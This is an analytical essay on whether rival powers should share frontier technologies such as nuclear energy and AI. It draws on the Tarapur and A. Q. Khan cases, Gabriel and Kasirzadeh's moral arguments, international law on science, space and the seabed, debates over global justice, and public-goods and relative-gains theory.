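# Sharing frontier technology between rival powers: the public-good case, the multipolar case and the obstacles

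## What can be shared, and with whom

States that compete for power also develop technologies that could benefit people far beyond their borders, such as nuclear energy, spaceflight and now advanced AI. Since 1945 diplomats, scientists and philosophers have argued over whether states should share frontier technology (technology that few states or firms can yet build) with rival powers (states that treat each other's gains in strength as a possible threat). The question is hard partly because "sharing" covers acts with very different consequences, such as supplying a country with reactor fuel and giving it a bomb design.

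In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for the power reactors that American firms built at Tarapur, in western India. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Congress responded with a law that required customers like India to put all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. India did not, and the American fuel stopped after 1980. France then took over the supply, followed by China and later Russia, according to *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a 2012 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. So the United States could not cut off the reactors' fuel by itself.

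Libya, by contrast, received documents on designing and manufacturing a nuclear weapon in late 2001 or early 2002, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Libya said that it never worked on a weapon, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judged that it could not have made the components. It renounced the whole programme in December 2003, but that could not recall the design. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) records that much of the network's sensitive material, including weapon-design information, existed as electronic files. Nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. A supplier of reactor fuel also keeps a continuing say because the reactor will need more, while a supplier of a design loses that influence once the design is delivered.

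### Dual use, export controls and the parts of an AI system

India's nuclear programme is also the textbook example of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. Canada supplied India with the CIRUS research reactor, which ran on American heavy water. The reactor started up in 1960 and went on to make weapons-grade plutonium, which India began extracting in 1964, according to *India Nuclear Milestones*, a chronology by the Wisconsin Project, a non-proliferation research group. India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". AI is an even clearer example of dual use, because a model that finds security flaws for engineers to fix can find the same flaws for attackers.

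An export control is a legal limit on providing goods, software, knowledge or access to foreigners. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary group of exporting states with common guidelines on what members may sell and to whom. American controls on AI fall mainly on advanced chips and the machines that make them. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) describes a January 2025 US Commerce Department rule that also covered certain model weights and access to large computing facilities. The government dropped that rule in May 2025.

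Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, which adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it. Because the weights are just a file, they are more like Khan's documents than Tarapur's uranium.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and gives customers access through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Zheng reports that leading Chinese models come with licences that let users alter, redistribute and sell them. Releasing the weights does not make a model fully open, because the developer can still keep the training data and code private.

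Compute is the processing power, mainly from specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) cites an estimate of $78 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. An open-weight model may be free to download, but running it for a million people still costs money. Single companies dominate some steps of chip production, as ASML does in lithography machines, and the United States and China control far more compute than any other country.

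### Five things that sharing can mean

The philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, define a technology as a reproducible combination of material resources, knowledge and operational infrastructure. A state can hand over one of these and keep the others, or keep all three and give away money or a vote instead.

Publishing knowledge makes it available to everyone at once, including rivals, so it is close to what economists call a public good. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported the chemical evidence for nuclear fission in a German journal in January 1939, and physicists in several countries were soon repeating the work. AI developers publish more selectively. Dennis and colleagues note that companies sometimes describe how they trained a model but rarely release everything another developer would need to replicate it. Even complete instructions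 would be of limited use to readers without the chips and data. Authors can stop publishing, but they cannot withdraw what they have already published.

Transferring the artefact or its design goes further, because the recipient gets something that works. Canada built a power reactor in Rajasthan that began operating in 1973, and Indian engineers used it as the model for later reactors that international inspectors did not monitor. In AI the closest equivalent is an open-weight release, such as that of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026. Physical objects can in principle be returned, and the nuclear agreement that the United States and India brought into force in 2008 gives either side a right to demand the return of material and equipment once cooperation has ended. But the holder would have to cooperate, and returning a reactor would not erase what local engineers had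 learned from it. A developer cannot recall released weights, because existing copies still run after it takes down the download page.

A supplier can also let others use a technology without handing it over. In 1988 the Soviet Union leased India a nuclear-powered submarine for three years, and India then returned it. An AI company does something similar when it sells access through an API and keeps the weights on its own servers. This is the easiest form of sharing to withdraw, since the company can close an account immediately and a cloud provider can cut off rented compute just as fast. But using a technology can help the recipient learn to build its own. The Indian Navy reportedly began work on its own nuclear submarine shortly after returning the Soviet one. AI firms worry that customers could do this faster by training an imitation on the model's answers, and *International Institutions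 for Advanced AI* (2023) gives that worry as a reason firms may restrict their APIs.

Sharing the proceeds of a technology transfers money but not the technology itself. The closest nuclear example is the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, in which contributions from member states pay for training and projects in other members, but that money comes from national budgets rather than nuclear profits. For AI, the best-known proposal is a "Windfall Trust" that would send a share of the returns from advanced AI to globally beneficial ends. A payer can stop future payments but cannot recover what the recipient has already spent. Money is usually the safest thing to give a rival, but Dennis and colleagues point out that it is fungible, so a government can spend it on clinics or on chips.

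The remaining option is to share decisions about how a technology is used. Under a 2010 arrangement, India may reprocess American-origin nuclear fuel (separate out the plutonium and uranium) only at two new plants and under procedures that both governments agreed to. A third plant would need a new agreement. Nothing comparable exists for frontier AI, though *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) collects proposals for a joint international laboratory or a "Multinational AGI Consortium" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). A party can usually leave such an arrangement. The 2008 agreement, for example, allows termination on one year's notice. But a member that left a joint laboratory would keep whatever its scientists had learned there.

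A supplier will prefer the forms that it can take back. Recipients have the opposite interest, because a foreign government can pressure them by threatening to switch off a service. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main hazards of sharing AI's benefits. India bargained over this risk and obtained an American promise to support a strategic reserve of reactor fuel. An Indian official then asserted a right to stockpile enough for the lifetime of the reactors, which would have made a cut-off much less effective. The State Department replied that the promise was not meant to protect India from the consequences of another nuclear test, and suggested that the United States might not supply so large a reserve.

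### Four recipients

Who receives the technology also matters. A rival government might use it against the supplier. An ally adds to the supplier's strength, at least while the alliance lasts. A poor country outside the rivalry is seldom a threat, but often cannot use the technology without further help. The people living under a rival government are distinct from that government, but can receive little without its permission. People who favour sharing often have one of these recipients in mind, and their argument may not apply to the others.

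Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue from human need that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. This entitlement belongs to individuals, so a farmer in inland China has it as fully as one in Malawi. It does not imply that the Chinese government should receive the weights of an American model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh separate the claim to benefit from any right to say how the technology is governed. They leave the mechanism open, which could be free access, ordinary markets or a global fund, and they would restrict uses such as surveillance by authoritarian states. In practice, however, medicine, schooling and networks mostly reach people through their own state, so a supplier who wants to help the population without giving the government anything will often have no way to do so.

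Strategic arguments support sharing with a different set of countries. The US Export-Import Bank finances purchases of American AI by low- and middle-income countries, though the sum is small, at nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023. Dennis and colleagues observe that expanding this financing would help the US counter Chinese influence. That is a reason to share AI with Kenya, but it is equally a reason to withhold it from China, and it gives Kenya no claim to anything once the US and China are competing elsewhere.

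The argument that no single power should hold a technology alone calls for yet another kind of sharing. It does support sharing with one or more rival governments, and it requires that they have independent capability. A share of the profits would not be enough, nor would an API account that the leading power could close. But this kind of sharing does little for the poor. Dennis and colleagues estimate that in January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription, at $20 a month, cost at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet access at the time. Sending model weights to a country without the compute to run them would not make subscriptions more affordable or bring more people online.

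Recipients also change category. The United States cut off India's fuel supply, but by 2005 the Bush administration was courting India as a strategic partner. A partner can also become a rival, so a supplier that shares in a form it cannot withdraw is betting on what the recipient will be in thirty years.

### Polarity, and who leads in AI

Scholars of international relations call an order unipolar when one state is well ahead of all others, bipolar when two are, and multipolar when three or more states or blocs hold comparable capability. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, describes AI as bipolar and adds that the rest of the world has little say in how the technology is built and governed. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese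 firms, but these firms make up only two poles because poles are states or blocs, not companies. Sharing adds a pole only if the recipient can then build or run the technology without the supplier's consent, so renting out access does not add one.

As of December 2026 American laboratories lead, and Chinese open-weight models follow some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December the leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger, because laboratories can have stronger models that they have not released. An earlier comparison by the research institute Epoch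 AI, going back to 2023, found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months as American restrictions take effect. By any of these estimates, the United States has capabilities it could share or withhold, but each stays exclusive for months rather than decades. Companies and governments can already run Kimi on their own systems, as Axios noted in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). China is therefore already sharing near-frontier AI with anyone who has the compute to run it, including the United States.

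## The moral claim that advanced technology should benefit everyone

Moonshot released Kimi's weights voluntarily, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the developers of frontier technology owe something to the rest of the world. Their argument starts from two inventions that spread in very different ways.

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births. The alternatives included caesarean sections, which were often fatal. The family kept the forceps secret for more than three generations because exclusive use was good for business, and hid them under surgical drapes while they worked. In 1723 Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon who had independently invented a similar device, demonstrated it in public. Within a decade forceps were part of ordinary medical practice in Europe.

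Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt in 1959. Volvo let other carmakers use the patent without paying royalties, and the belt spread quickly. It has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is entitled to gain materially from advanced technology, a thesis they call the Central Claim. By "advanced" they mean a technology that changes many parts of life, as electricity did, and that could do enormous good. "Materially" means that people must be able to get the goods or services, so an online clinic doesn't benefit a village without internet access. Inventors may still earn more than everyone else, but they may not keep the whole benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh dispute the view that whoever builds a thing owns it outright. They argue that ownership imposes a duty on everyone else to leave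 the thing alone, and that it is hard to explain how one party's work could create such a duty, especially when many others contributed. Both work at Google DeepMind, which would bear some of the duties they describe and would also gain from their view that selling a product widely and cheaply can sometimes be enough.

### Five arguments for the Central Claim

The argument from human rights starts with people's rights to basic needs such as food, health care, shelter and schooling. Where a technology is the only way, or the best feasible way, to meet one of these needs, those who go without have a claim on it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a short list of rights so that readers who doubt, say, a right to paid holidays can still agree. They accept that most uses of AI are not yet necessary in this sense, though predicting extreme weather might be. Once a person's basic needs are met, human rights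 give them no further claim to the technology.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when a government cannot or will not meet its human rights duties, those duties pass to whoever has the capacity to help. This is their reply to the objection that human rights bind governments, not engineers. Their reply seems right, but a government with plenty of money and near-frontier AI of its own still has the primary duty to provide for its citizens. The argument therefore gives an American company a much stronger reason to serve people in Malawi than people in China.

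Beneficence, the duty to do good, is broader. Act consequentialism, one version of it, holds that people must always bring about the best outcome they can. Many philosophers think that asks too much, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a weaker principle, that you ought to do something extraordinarily good if you can do it with little sacrifice. This covers any benefit to anyone and has no upper limit. But building frontier AI takes huge sums and years of effort, which seems like a large sacrifice. They reply that the sacrifice should be judged against the gain, which could be vast if the technology spreads to billions of people. Much of the money and effort has also already been spent by the time anyone asks about sharing, although developers who expected to give everything away might not invest next time.

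That reply is more convincing about money than about security. If a rival could use the technology against the supplier, the expected harm might be as large as the benefit, and much of that harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision. The weaker principle would then not apply.

A third argument concerns luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and no child chooses where to be born. If it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, those who are better off have some responsibility to even out the chances, and technology is a powerful way to do it. The argument applies to everyone in the world, regardless of who caused the inequality, and for as long as unchosen inequality lasts. One objection is that cash could be shared instead of technology. Gabriel and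 Kasirzadeh answer that governments are not sending the cash, and that access to technology shapes which opportunities people have later. They offer less in reply to a deeper objection, that a situation can be unfair without anyone having a duty to fix it. Defenders can insist that fairness matters, as most people think it does in daily life, but this gives a reader who rejects the premise little reason to change their mind.

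Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also appeal to what they call the global tree of knowledge. Every invention draws on a stock of ideas built up over centuries. Modern AI depends on the logic of Leibniz and Boole, on publicly funded research and on data from the open internet. The sociologist Robert Merton described a norm that scientists who draw on common knowledge should add to it, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh extend this norm to material benefits. They add that many living people, including miners, teachers and taxpayers, also contribute and should get a fair return.

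The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people owe nothing for benefits that others thrust upon them. If your neighbours set up a loudspeaker and play music you enjoy, they cannot force you to take a turn running it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that this does not apply to AI companies, because they seek out public knowledge, gather it on an industrial scale and make money from it. This is a good reply, and it makes the tree of knowledge argument the hardest of the five for an AI company to dismiss.

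It is less clear that the argument covers everyone. Small children and the inhabitants of remote islands have contributed little to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that nobody can measure each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to spread the benefits to all. That is a reason for a universal scheme, but it does not show that each person has earned a share. They concede that a strictly universal version may need a further premise, such as common ownership of the earth's natural resources. The debt has no fixed end point, though its size may depend on what people contributed. The argument has force for rivals because Chinese miners and researchers have contributed to American AI, and their claim does not depend on being poor.

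The last argument extends standards of justice from countries to the world economy. Within a country, these standards apply to the main institutions because citizens cooperate through them, cannot easily escape them and must obey them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that global trade, finance and treaties now share these features. They think the present system is unjust, pointing to lopsided trade rules and to the 650 million people who go hungry. They argue that those who profit from an unjust system have a duty to help repair it, and that technology companies profit greatly. The duty is owed to everyone whose life the world economy shapes. A duty of repair would presumably weaken if the economy became just, but that could require much more than ending hunger. Critics reply that the more demanding standards of justice apply only within a state. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that today's economy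 fails even the modest standards that many of these critics accept.

They do not claim that any one of these arguments settles the matter. Human rights arguments are strongest for the very poor but support only limited obligations. The other arguments support broader obligations but rest on premises that more people dispute. Together, the arguments make a good case that developers owe something to nearly everyone, but a much weaker case for any particular amount.

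### What the law obliges states to do

Governments accepted a version of this idea long before AI. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The article also protects the material interests of authors and inventors. Latin American delegates championed the right because they saw access to science as a condition of economic development.

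Unlike the Declaration, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) is a treaty, and Article 15 commits its parties to recognising everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. China ratified it in 2001. The United States, which has the most advanced AI, signed the Covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so it has no duty under Article 15 to share that technology.

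Even the parties have given the right to science little attention. Treatment Action Group (2020), a health advocacy organisation, noted that scholars had called it "the forgotten human right". The fullest account of what the right requires is the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020). The Committee monitors the Covenant, and its guidance is authoritative but does not bind states as the treaty does. It counts both scientific knowledge and products such as vaccines as benefits. Under the comment, a government must ensure access within its own country to the applications of science that are critical to health and other basic rights. Rich states should also fund research and training in poorer ones, share benefits with developing countries in particular, and ensure that their multinational companies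 respect the right abroad.

A government may restrict access, but only by law, for the general welfare and by the least restrictive means that would work. The Committee also wants states to cooperate against dangerous technologies, such as autonomous weapons that use AI. So a party to the Covenant could lawfully withhold a dangerous model if it could justify doing so, but a blanket ban on scientific contact with a rival would be harder to defend. The Committee does not require any government to hand a particular machine or design to another.

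Article I of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty (text published by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, UNOOSA) requires states to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, and calls this "the province of all mankind". Hobe (2007), in *Outer Space as the Province of Mankind*, considers the article legally binding but finds its consequences disputed. Developing countries read it as a concrete duty to cooperate to their advantage, while the space powers denied that any such duty existed. Christol (1997) sides with the space powers on the main point, concluding that a state able to exploit space did not have to share any specific asset and that sharing was to be voluntary.

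Developing countries sought firmer terms, but the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on International Cooperation in the Exploration and Use of Outer Space* (1996) left states "free to determine all aspects of their participation" in joint work. Practice has moved the same way. INTELSAT, a satellite communications organisation with about 140 member states, began on a non-profit basis and went private in 2000. The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further than the 1967 treaty by making the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but in 2024 it had only 17 parties, none of which had launched its own astronauts.

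The law of the sea comes closest to a real duty to share. The United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, part of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, apply to the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. The minerals there are "the common heritage of mankind", and no state may claim them. The International Seabed Authority, which acts for mankind as a whole, must provide for equitable sharing of the financial benefits and promote the transfer of mining technology to developing states.

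The 1982 text backed this up by requiring mining contractors to make their technology available, on commercial terms, to the Enterprise, the Authority's mining arm. In 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that set this requirement aside. The Enterprise and developing states must now look for the technology on the open market or through joint ventures, and if they fail, the Authority may ask contractors and their governments to help. UNCLOS Debate's *Technology Transfer*, which rebuts American objections to the Convention, adds that no party has to disclose information if doing so would harm its essential security interests.

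In both space and the deep sea, governments kept the language about mankind but made technology transfer voluntary or commercial. The analogy with AI is also weaker than it looks, because AI models already have owners, whereas nobody owned the seabed when states declared its minerals a common heritage. The sharing of proceeds is the part of the seabed regime that carries over most easily to AI.

### Whether justice stops at the border

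Many philosophers think that states owe more to their own citizens than to foreigners, which would limit the arguments from luck and from the world economy. John Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, he applied this principle only inside the state. He thought that peoples have a duty to help societies whose conditions prevent them from having decent institutions, but that this duty ends once those societies have such institutions, however unequal the countries remain.

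Rawls defended the cut-off with an example of two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely life, and decades later the first is twice as wealthy. To Rawls, it seems wrong to tax the first to support the second. Charles Beitz replies, according to Drew's slides on the Oxford Philosophical Society's website, that Rawls treats peoples as if they were individuals. A person can fairly bear the results of their own choices, but a child born in the poorer country did not choose its economic policy. Rawls also attributed a country's poverty mainly to its own political culture, whereas Thomas Pogge argues that global economic institutions do a great deal to keep poor countries poor.

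Thomas Nagel limits duties of equality to members of the same state because of coercion. A state forces its laws on its citizens and claims to act in their name, so it owes them a justification that includes treating them fairly relative to one another. No world government does this, so in Nagel's view Americans and Chinese, for example, have no comparable duty of equality to each other. Nagel does accept humanitarian duties to everyone, which *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* describes as duties to bring people up to a threshold of basic needs, without comparing how much each person has.

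Miller (2013), in *Justice for Earthlings*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He holds that principles of justice grow out of particular social contexts, so national boundaries make global justice different from justice at home. This view still allows for duties to foreigners. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Miller's work for the idea that when a state fails its people, responsibility can pass to others who are able to help.

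Cosmopolitans think that justice applies to all people regardless of nationality, and they regard national borders as arbitrary. Pogge calls nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race or social class. Beitz argues that trade has made the world a single scheme of cooperation, so principles of justice should cover all of it. Simon Caney would apply standards such as fair equality of opportunity worldwide. Brian Barry was unconvinced by Beitz's argument, because people have traded pots and weapons since prehistory and nobody thinks the Beaker Folk formed one society with their trading partners.

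Barry is right that trade alone is not enough, but cosmopolitans can also point to coercion. International rules come with sanctions, and few people can opt out of the world economy. An American export control can stop a company in a third country from buying chips, though nobody there had a vote on it. Nagel would probably answer that the United States does not impose the rule in foreigners' name. That is true, but it seems odd that a government should owe people less justification because it never claimed to represent them. Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, argues that by Nagel's own account of authority and justice, standards of justice should apply to the system of states as a whole. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, who answer Nagel in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006), argue for global duties that go beyond emergency relief but fall short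 of what fellow citizens owe each other.

The two sides disagree less about sharing technology in practice than in theory. Nagel, Rawls and Miller can all support getting essential medicines, or an AI tool that does comparable good, to people who lack the basics. They disagree with the cosmopolitans about people who already have enough, which includes most people in a rich or middle-income rival country. Cosmopolitans hold that justice gives these people a substantial claim to foreign technology, while the national-priority view gives them little claim.

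### From a claim to benefit to a claim to capability

Even if cosmopolitans are right that a teacher in Chengdu has as strong a claim to benefit from American AI as a teacher in Chicago, it does not follow that the Chinese government should receive the model weights. Advocates of sharing them would also have to show that the teacher cannot benefit unless the government has the weights, that the government would pass the benefit on, and that the harm it could do with them would not outweigh the good.

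Forceps and seat belts meet these conditions easily. A surgeon cannot use forceps without having a pair, a carmaker cannot fit the belt without the design, and neither invention is much use in a war. Because the Chamberlens kept forceps to themselves, other practitioners' patients could not benefit from them. With AI, people can benefit without having the model themselves, as the teacher does when using one that runs on somebody else's servers. The opening examples therefore support the claim that everyone should benefit, but they are poor guides to who should hold the weights of a frontier model.

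Dual-use harm is the clearest reason to stop short of transfer. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that scientists may have to restrict dangerous knowledge, and suggest that they deliver tools or services instead. Such restrictions need not be selfish, because the human rights that support sharing can also justify them. If a government could use a model to shut down hospitals in a neighbouring country, withholding the model would help protect the patients' rights.

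But the exception covers only dangerous capabilities. It would not justify withholding a model for diagnosing crop disease just because a rival's farmers would grow more food. The exception also weakens when the rival already has something nearly as good. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the leading American model, so withholding an American model may allow some time to prepare defences, but it will not keep the underlying capability from China for long.

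The other problem is that a government may keep the benefits from its people. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh criticise the international practice of letting whoever rules a country sell its natural resources, since the money often goes to the rulers. Giving such rulers a powerful technology on their people's behalf would repeat the mistake, and might also help them stay in power. How far this applies to China is debatable. The Chinese government has brought electricity and mobile networks to almost the whole population, but it also censors what people can read on those networks. A supplier would have to consider the particular government and technology. Rawls's principles of international justice govern relations between peoples and reach individuals only indirectly. Even so, his duty of assistance would not entitle a rich rival to a model's weights, because it covers only peoples whose conditions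 prevent them from having decent institutions.

A developer with good reason to keep its weights private still has a duty to deliver the benefit some other way, through a service or a share of the proceeds (later sections discuss schemes for doing this). It needs a further reason to refuse ordinary access to everyone in a country, because a student using a chatbot to prepare for a chemistry exam poses much less danger than an army with the weights. If the rival government blocks the service, that government bears most of the blame.

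But services alone may not satisfy the right to science. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights reads it as a right to take part in science as well as to receive the results, and notes that the French, Spanish and Russian texts of the Declaration refer to participating where the English says "share". It also warns that telling poor states to stick to applied science would widen the gap in knowledge and power. This supports a claim to some kinds of capability: education, research contacts and the means to adapt technology to local needs. Merton's norm also supports that claim, since it concerns sharing the findings themselves. Neither amounts to a right to a finished frontier system. A government that wants one for its own security needs a different argument, about the danger of leaving such power in a single country's hands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list non-domination among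 the further considerations that could support their view, but their five arguments do not depend on it.

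## Public goods and relative gains: why rivals leave shared benefits unclaimed

A government that rejects the moral arguments for sharing technology might still share it out of self-interest, but two bodies of theory explain why it often doesn't. Economists have shown how a group can fail to provide something that would benefit every member. Political scientists have argued that a state may turn down a gain because its rival would gain more.

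### Public goods and who pays for them

One party can use a public good without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily exclude others from it. A published warning that an asteroid is heading for Earth is a public good, but a loaf of bread is not, because eating it leaves less for others and its owner can easily keep it from them.

Suppose a network of telescopes costs 12 and is worth 5 to each of three states. Its total value is 15, so the states should build it. But no state will build it alone, because it would pay 12 for something worth only 5 to it. If the three split the cost equally, each pays 4 and gains 1 overall.

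Even this simple deal can fail. Two states won't build the network by themselves, since they would pay 12 for a combined benefit of 10. The third knows that the others need it, so it can offer just 2, which leaves them paying 5 each and gaining nothing. If all three try this, they raise only 6 and the telescopes don't get built. If there is a fourth state that also values the network at 5, any three can afford it, so each has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free riding.

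States also have to decide how much of a public good to supply. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson showed that the amount is efficient when the marginal benefits (what one more unit is worth to each user), summed over all users, equal the marginal cost. Suppose each telescope costs 12, and the first is worth 8 to each of three states, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 2. The combined benefits are 24, 18, 12 and 6, so the states should build three. A state that counts only its own benefit builds none, because even the first telescope is worth only 8 to it. Samuelson also saw that each party has a reason to understate how much it wants the good, in the hope of paying less.

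The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) argues that the chances of supplying a global public good depend on how countries' efforts combine. For "best-shot" goods, only the best single effort counts. If an asteroid threatened Earth, for example, one successful mission to deflect it would protect everyone, and a second would add nothing. NASA tested deflection in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos, which changed its orbit. Best-shot goods are the easiest to supply, because a single rich country may want the result enough to pay for all of it.

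Other goods, called weakest-link goods, depend on whoever does least. Smallpox vaccination had to succeed everywhere, since the virus could spread again from any country where it survived. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the eradication campaign during the Cold War, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. A rich country gains by helping whichever country is furthest behind on such a good, even if that country is a rival. The security of dangerous AI models is partly a weakest-link good, because if three companies hold equally dangerous weights, a thief will target the one with the weakest security.

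Climate change is the standard example of summed effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so each wind farm that replaces a coal plant helps a little. A country pays the full cost of its own cuts but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it has a strong incentive to free ride. Sharing technology can help by making the cuts cheaper. If a better battery design makes clean power cheaper than coal, countries will switch out of self-interest.

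### Which parts of a frontier technology are public goods

People often call AI or nuclear energy a public good as a whole. But the parts differ a great deal.

| Part of the technology | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the holder exclude outsiders? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | No | No | Close to a public good |
| Released model weights | No | Not after release | Close to a public good, for those with compute |
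| Access to a closed model | Very little, until the servers are full | Yes | Club good |
| Compute | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Military lead | Sharing it removes it | Yes | Positional good |

A club good is something that many people can use at once but that outsiders can be kept from using, like satellite television. Access to a closed model only roughly fits this description, because each answer uses compute that other customers can't use at the same time. Chinese officials call their country's open models an "international public good", a term that fits the weights better than the data centres needed to run them.

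A military lead is what economists call a positional good, because its value depends on others not having it. If the United States gave China an equally good system for finding submarines, neither country would have a lead, however they split the cost.

The economic case for sharing is mainly that exclusion is wasteful. When adding a user costs nothing, keeping someone out denies them a benefit and gives nobody else more. This argument applies to published ideas and, for parties able to run them, model weights. It applies partly to closed models, since it supports pricing access close to the cost of running them, but not giving everyone free accounts. Chips are like any other equipment that can be sold or donated, and the argument gives no reason to share a military lead.

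The public-good argument also assumes that the thing shared is beneficial. A recipe for a more contagious virus is as easy to copy as a recipe for a vaccine, and publishing it makes the danger available to everyone. So the argument is most convincing for knowledge that helps people and is of little use to an attacker, such as methods for testing whether a model is safe, ways of protecting model weights from theft, or better weather forecasts. Whether to release the weights of the most capable models is a harder question, because the same weights carry both the benefits and the dangers.

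### Who would pay for inventions that everyone can copy

Developers object that if rivals can copy an invention for free, nobody will pay to invent it. If a company spends $100 million training a model and must then release the weights, competitors can offer the same model at the cost of running it. That leaves the company no margin to recover its $100 million, and a company that expects this may not train the model at all. Free sharing would then widen access to existing technology but reduce the amount of new technology developed.

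This is a serious objection to compulsory, immediate release, but less so to sharing in general, because there are other ways to pay inventors. A patent gives the inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the design. Governments can also offer prizes or fund the research themselves. American taxpayers paid for the GPS satellites because their armed forces needed them, and anyone on Earth can now use the civilian signal for free. Inventors also don't need to capture most of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the social value of their innovations since 1948. This suggests room for much wider sharing, though it doesn't show that they would have innovated for nothing.

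Some companies share voluntarily because they make money another way. Volvo gave away its seat belt patent and continued to sell cars. Moonshot can release Kimi's weights and still charge customers who would rather use Moonshot's servers than buy their own.

These replies deal only with the profit motive. Governments also fund technology to get ahead of their rivals, as the United States did with the Apollo programme, and no patent or prize replaces that motive. Congress would probably have spent less if it had known that Moscow would receive every Apollo design. A delay before release might preserve part of the motive, since a two-year lead still has some value. But the desire to stay ahead of a rival falls outside the economics of public goods. Free riding does not explain why a state that has already paid for a technology would refuse to share it, when sharing would often add almost no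 cost.

### Grieco's formula for relative gains

The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that a state may refuse a deal that would make it richer because it cares about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with what its rival gains. No world government protects states from attack, so each must worry that a partner that gains more from a deal will later use that advantage against it. Grieco was criticizing liberal theorists, who thought that cheating was the main obstacle to cooperation. On his view, a deal can fail even if both sides are certain to keep it.

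The formula for a deal's value to a state is U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them. The state accepts the deal if U is above zero.

Suppose a joint research programme would bring the first state a gain of 10 and its rival a gain of 14. The deal's value to the first state is then U = 10 − 4k, where k is the weight it puts on the gap of 4 between the two gains. If k is 1, the deal is worth 6 and the state accepts. If k is 2.5, the state is indifferent. If k is 3, the deal is worth −2 and the state refuses, giving up a real gain of 10.

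A side payment can make the deal acceptable to the first state. If the rival hands over 2, both gain 12, and with no gap between them the first state accepts however large its k. A smaller payment is often enough. At k = 3, anything above about 0.3 works, because each unit paid raises the first state's gain by one and narrows the gap by two. The rival should be willing to pay, since it still gains far more than it would from no deal.

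In practice, the two sides have to agree on how much each would gain. If American officials think China would gain more from an exchange of AI researchers, and Chinese officials think the United States would, each side will expect compensation from the other. The compensation must also suit the kind of loss. Cash may satisfy a finance ministry, but a defence ministry worried about missile guidance will want something that restores the military balance.

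Grieco expected k to be lower between allies and higher between old enemies, and to rise when a state is in decline or when its partner can easily turn gains into other kinds of power. By these criteria, the American-Chinese relationship in AI is close to a worst case. His main evidence came from a much less hostile relationship, in the trade codes that the United States and the European Community negotiated in the 1970s. The Community resisted extending the code on government purchasing to state-owned companies, partly for fear that American exporters would gain more. Grieco's theory could explain that resistance, but so could ordinary lobbying by European companies that wanted to keep out competitors.

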